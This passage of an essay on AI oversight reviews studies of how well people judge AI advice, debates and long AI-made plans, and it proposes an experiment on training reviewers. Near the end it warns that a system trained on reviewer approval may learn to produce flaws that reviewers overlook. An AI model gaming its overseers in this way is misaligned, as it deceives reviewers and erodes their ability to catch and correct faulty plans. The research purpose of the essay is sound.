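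Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people became more confident in AI answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues used models from 2023, and newer models' errors may be harder to expose by questioning.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar pattern with a newer model. They chose questions on which the model was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, with reasons. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the model's 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Across the whole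 set of questions, people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9 percent of them, so even a perfect way of combining their answers would have added little.

Xu and colleagues also had the model divide each question into smaller ones. This helped with factual questions and long texts but not with detecting deception, probably because the smaller questions were about a conversation's topic rather than whether someone in it was deceiving the others. Reviewing a plan in pieces could fail in the same way. Each step of the power plan is sensible on its own, so a reviewer who checks the steps one at a time will miss a fault in their order.

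Some knowledge of the subject helps people judge AI suggestions, but not enough to make their judgment reliable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on teaching decisions. Wrong AI suggestions led both groups into errors. Tutors given a wrong suggestion made the wrong decision 66.0 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for the public.

Reviewers can also say that they don't know and ask for more time, but AI advice seems to make this less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which almost everyone with AI advice stopped choosing "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with AI advice got 27.5 percent of their answers right, compared with 75.9 percent for people without it, yet those with the advice were more confident. Paying people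 for accuracy helped only partly.

People who use AI every day describe similar habits. In interviews for *Waypoint* (2026), a study of how programmers review coding agents' plans, one participant said they read at most a page before accepting. Another said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter". These are anecdotes, but a reviewer has far more reason to skim a 300-page plan.

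### What feedback changes

If people learned from experience which advice to trust, these problems might shrink over time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, with four experiments on questions about science, logic and probability. In the third experiment, 420 students got advice from an AI that was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. Some students learned the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued against that answer.

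| Students who talked with the adviser | Persuaded by an adviser with a good record | Persuaded by one with a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students learned whom to trust when they got feedback, but the adviser's record made no significant difference when they didn't. In the first two experiments, however, students resisted false claims better than true ones on their first question, before the adviser had any record. So they could sometimes judge an argument on its merits, at least when they already felt sure of the answer.

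The third experiment also compared conversations with bare hints, which stated an answer and gave no reasons. Conversations led 42 percent of students to abandon a correct answer, and hints led 17 percent to do so. This suggests that an AI helper should point to a question and leave the arguing to others. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports this with its fact-checking experiments. On items the AI got wrong, people whose AI help consisted of search results, evidence or a debate did no worse than people without help.

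### Two AI systems that disagree

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Debate appeals to reviewers because each system has a reason to raise whatever the other leaves out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people on ten scientific topics they knew little about. About half began with a false belief about the topic.

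After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI consultant argued for one answer, chosen without regard to whether it was true, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. Working back from the percentages gives 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultant group. With groups of that size, the confidence interval for the final 9-point difference is about −6 to 24 points.

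The same study includes a rare test of transfer. For example, some people read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answered a question about a supersonic aircraft accident in 2000. Accuracy on the new question was 58.4 percent, compared with 50.6 percent before the debate. Carro and colleagues say the benefit transfers, but the difference was not significant. Any transfer here would also be near transfer, because the new question followed immediately and concerned the same topic.

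Perhaps AI systems should do the judging as well. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of debates about COVID-19 were right 70.1 percent of the time, and AI judges that imitated people with various beliefs were right 78.5 percent. But Carro and colleagues found that debates did not clearly help most AI judges and made some less accurate.

All of these experiments gave people a specific claim to judge. Two systems could argue well for hours about whether the power plan will cut bills without either mentioning the old stations.

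### Why a plan is harder to check than a proof

People can sometimes rely on AI work they don't understand. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced an AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. According to the company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof during the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

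Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and began writing a shorter explanation. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that he believed the proof before he understood it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through it. He had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis but no longer considered himself an expert on it.

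Computers can also check proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take about 200 days to read at one line a second without a break. People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

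No program can certify the power plan the way Lean certified the proof. A computer can check the sums and simulate the grid, but the result depends on what the station owners will do, and the simulation is wrong if it assumes that they stay. The reviewer must also decide before anyone knows whether the plan works, whereas the four mathematicians could take weeks over a proof that Lean had already accepted.

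The reviewer may then learn very little from the outcome. If the next three winters are mild, the flawed plan will look like a success. If there is a shortage in the fourth, officials may blame the weather. Jones and colleagues likewise argue that feedback on AI advice in general is often late, mixed up with other causes or missing.

### Can reviewers keep up?

An optimist can say that reviewers don't need to match the AI system, only to ask one good question, which a specialist can help them answer. General rules can carry over, as they did in the experiments on statistics and forecasting, and a question on the form can remind reviewers of a rule they know. Reviewers can also learn on the job, by calling the station owners or asking why the committee meets so late. Catching even a modest share of flawed plans is worthwhile, since a single one could leave a region without power.

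The case against is that the plans that matter most are the least like the lessons. A capable AI system can check its own plans for every concept in the reviewers' course, so the flaws that remain will mostly be of other kinds. Suppose that of 100 flaws, the taught concepts cover 60. The system removes 54 of those before anyone sees the plans, but only 4 of the other 40. That leaves 42 flaws, of which the concepts cover 6, so c falls from 0.6 to 0.14. Even with the question on the form, reviewers now catch about 9 percent of the remaining flaws:

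0.14 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.09

The plans have 58 fewer flaws than before, but the reviewers add little. If developers also train the system on which plans reviewers approve, it may learn to produce flaws that reviewers overlook, without anyone intending this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites research with a similar result. In four games that tested ways of supervising AI, every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

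Learning on the job is a weaker answer than it seems, because the students who never saw the correct answers did not learn which adviser to trust. But the pessimistic case also rests on a guess, since nobody has measured how quickly c falls as AI systems improve. Capable systems may also keep making ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting that a station can close.

### An experiment that would test it

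Researchers could investigate much of this disagreement by randomly assigning people who review plans for a living to one of three half-day courses. One would teach irreversibility with software plans only. Another would teach it with varied examples, comparisons and near misses. The third, an active control, would teach how to write a clear report.

Three months later, an employer with no visible link to the course would give them sixteen long AI plans to review as ordinary paid work, on subjects such as electricity, ports and pensions. The delay would matter because such lessons can fade. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which describes what a proper test of teaching about AI would need, notes that protection against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a reminder. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) cites a Facebook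 campaign that temporarily made Americans 26.5 percent better at telling true news from false.

Specialists would prepare a sound and a flawed version of each plan, and each reviewer would see only one version. Four of a reviewer's sixteen plans would contain the taught flaw, two would contain a flaw of another kind, and ten would be sound, including some near misses. The plans with other flaws would show whether the lesson makes reviewers overlook flaws it didn't cover, and the sound plans would show whether it makes them too suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training* describes lessons that helped people recognise AI-made images but often made them doubt real ones too.

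A third of the people from each course would get no help during the reviews. Another third would have the question about irreversibility on their form, and the rest would get a question chosen by an AI system. For some plans, the researchers would make the system choose the wrong question to measure how much harm that does.

The main measure would be whether a written objection identifies the flaw, since a reviewer can reject a plan for a bad reason. The researchers would also count wrong objections, questions and requests for more time, and record the reviewers' confidence. Afterwards, they would return the missed plans to the reviewers who had worked without help and name the concept. If 24 percent of these reviewers caught a taught flaw unaided and the total rose to 80 percent after the hint, then a is about 0.8 and n is 0.24/0.80, or 0.3.

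Suppose the control course leads to a catch rate of 10 percent and the varied course to 24 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, the study needs about 109 people per group if each judges one flawed plan:

people per group = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.76) / 0.14² = 109

With four such plans per person, and a correlation of 0.2 between one plan and the next, about 44 people per group would be enough. Three courses and three kinds of help make nine groups, or about 400 people.

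If the varied course raised the catch rate among reviewers who got no help, the optimists would be right about people noticing the flaw on their own, at least after three months. If it helped only people with the question on their form, an employer should spend more on forms than on courses. If reviewers still missed the flaw after hearing the concept, they would need to learn about electricity, ports and pensions. To test learning on the job, the researchers could tell half of the reviewers what a simulation predicted for each plan, then give all the reviewers sixteen more plans.

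The experiment could not measure c, because the specialists can plant only flaws they understand. To estimate c, researchers could collect plans that failed in practice and ask independent judges how many of the failures a taught concept would have covered. Most recorded failures come from human-made plans, so the estimate might be too high for plans made by a more capable system.
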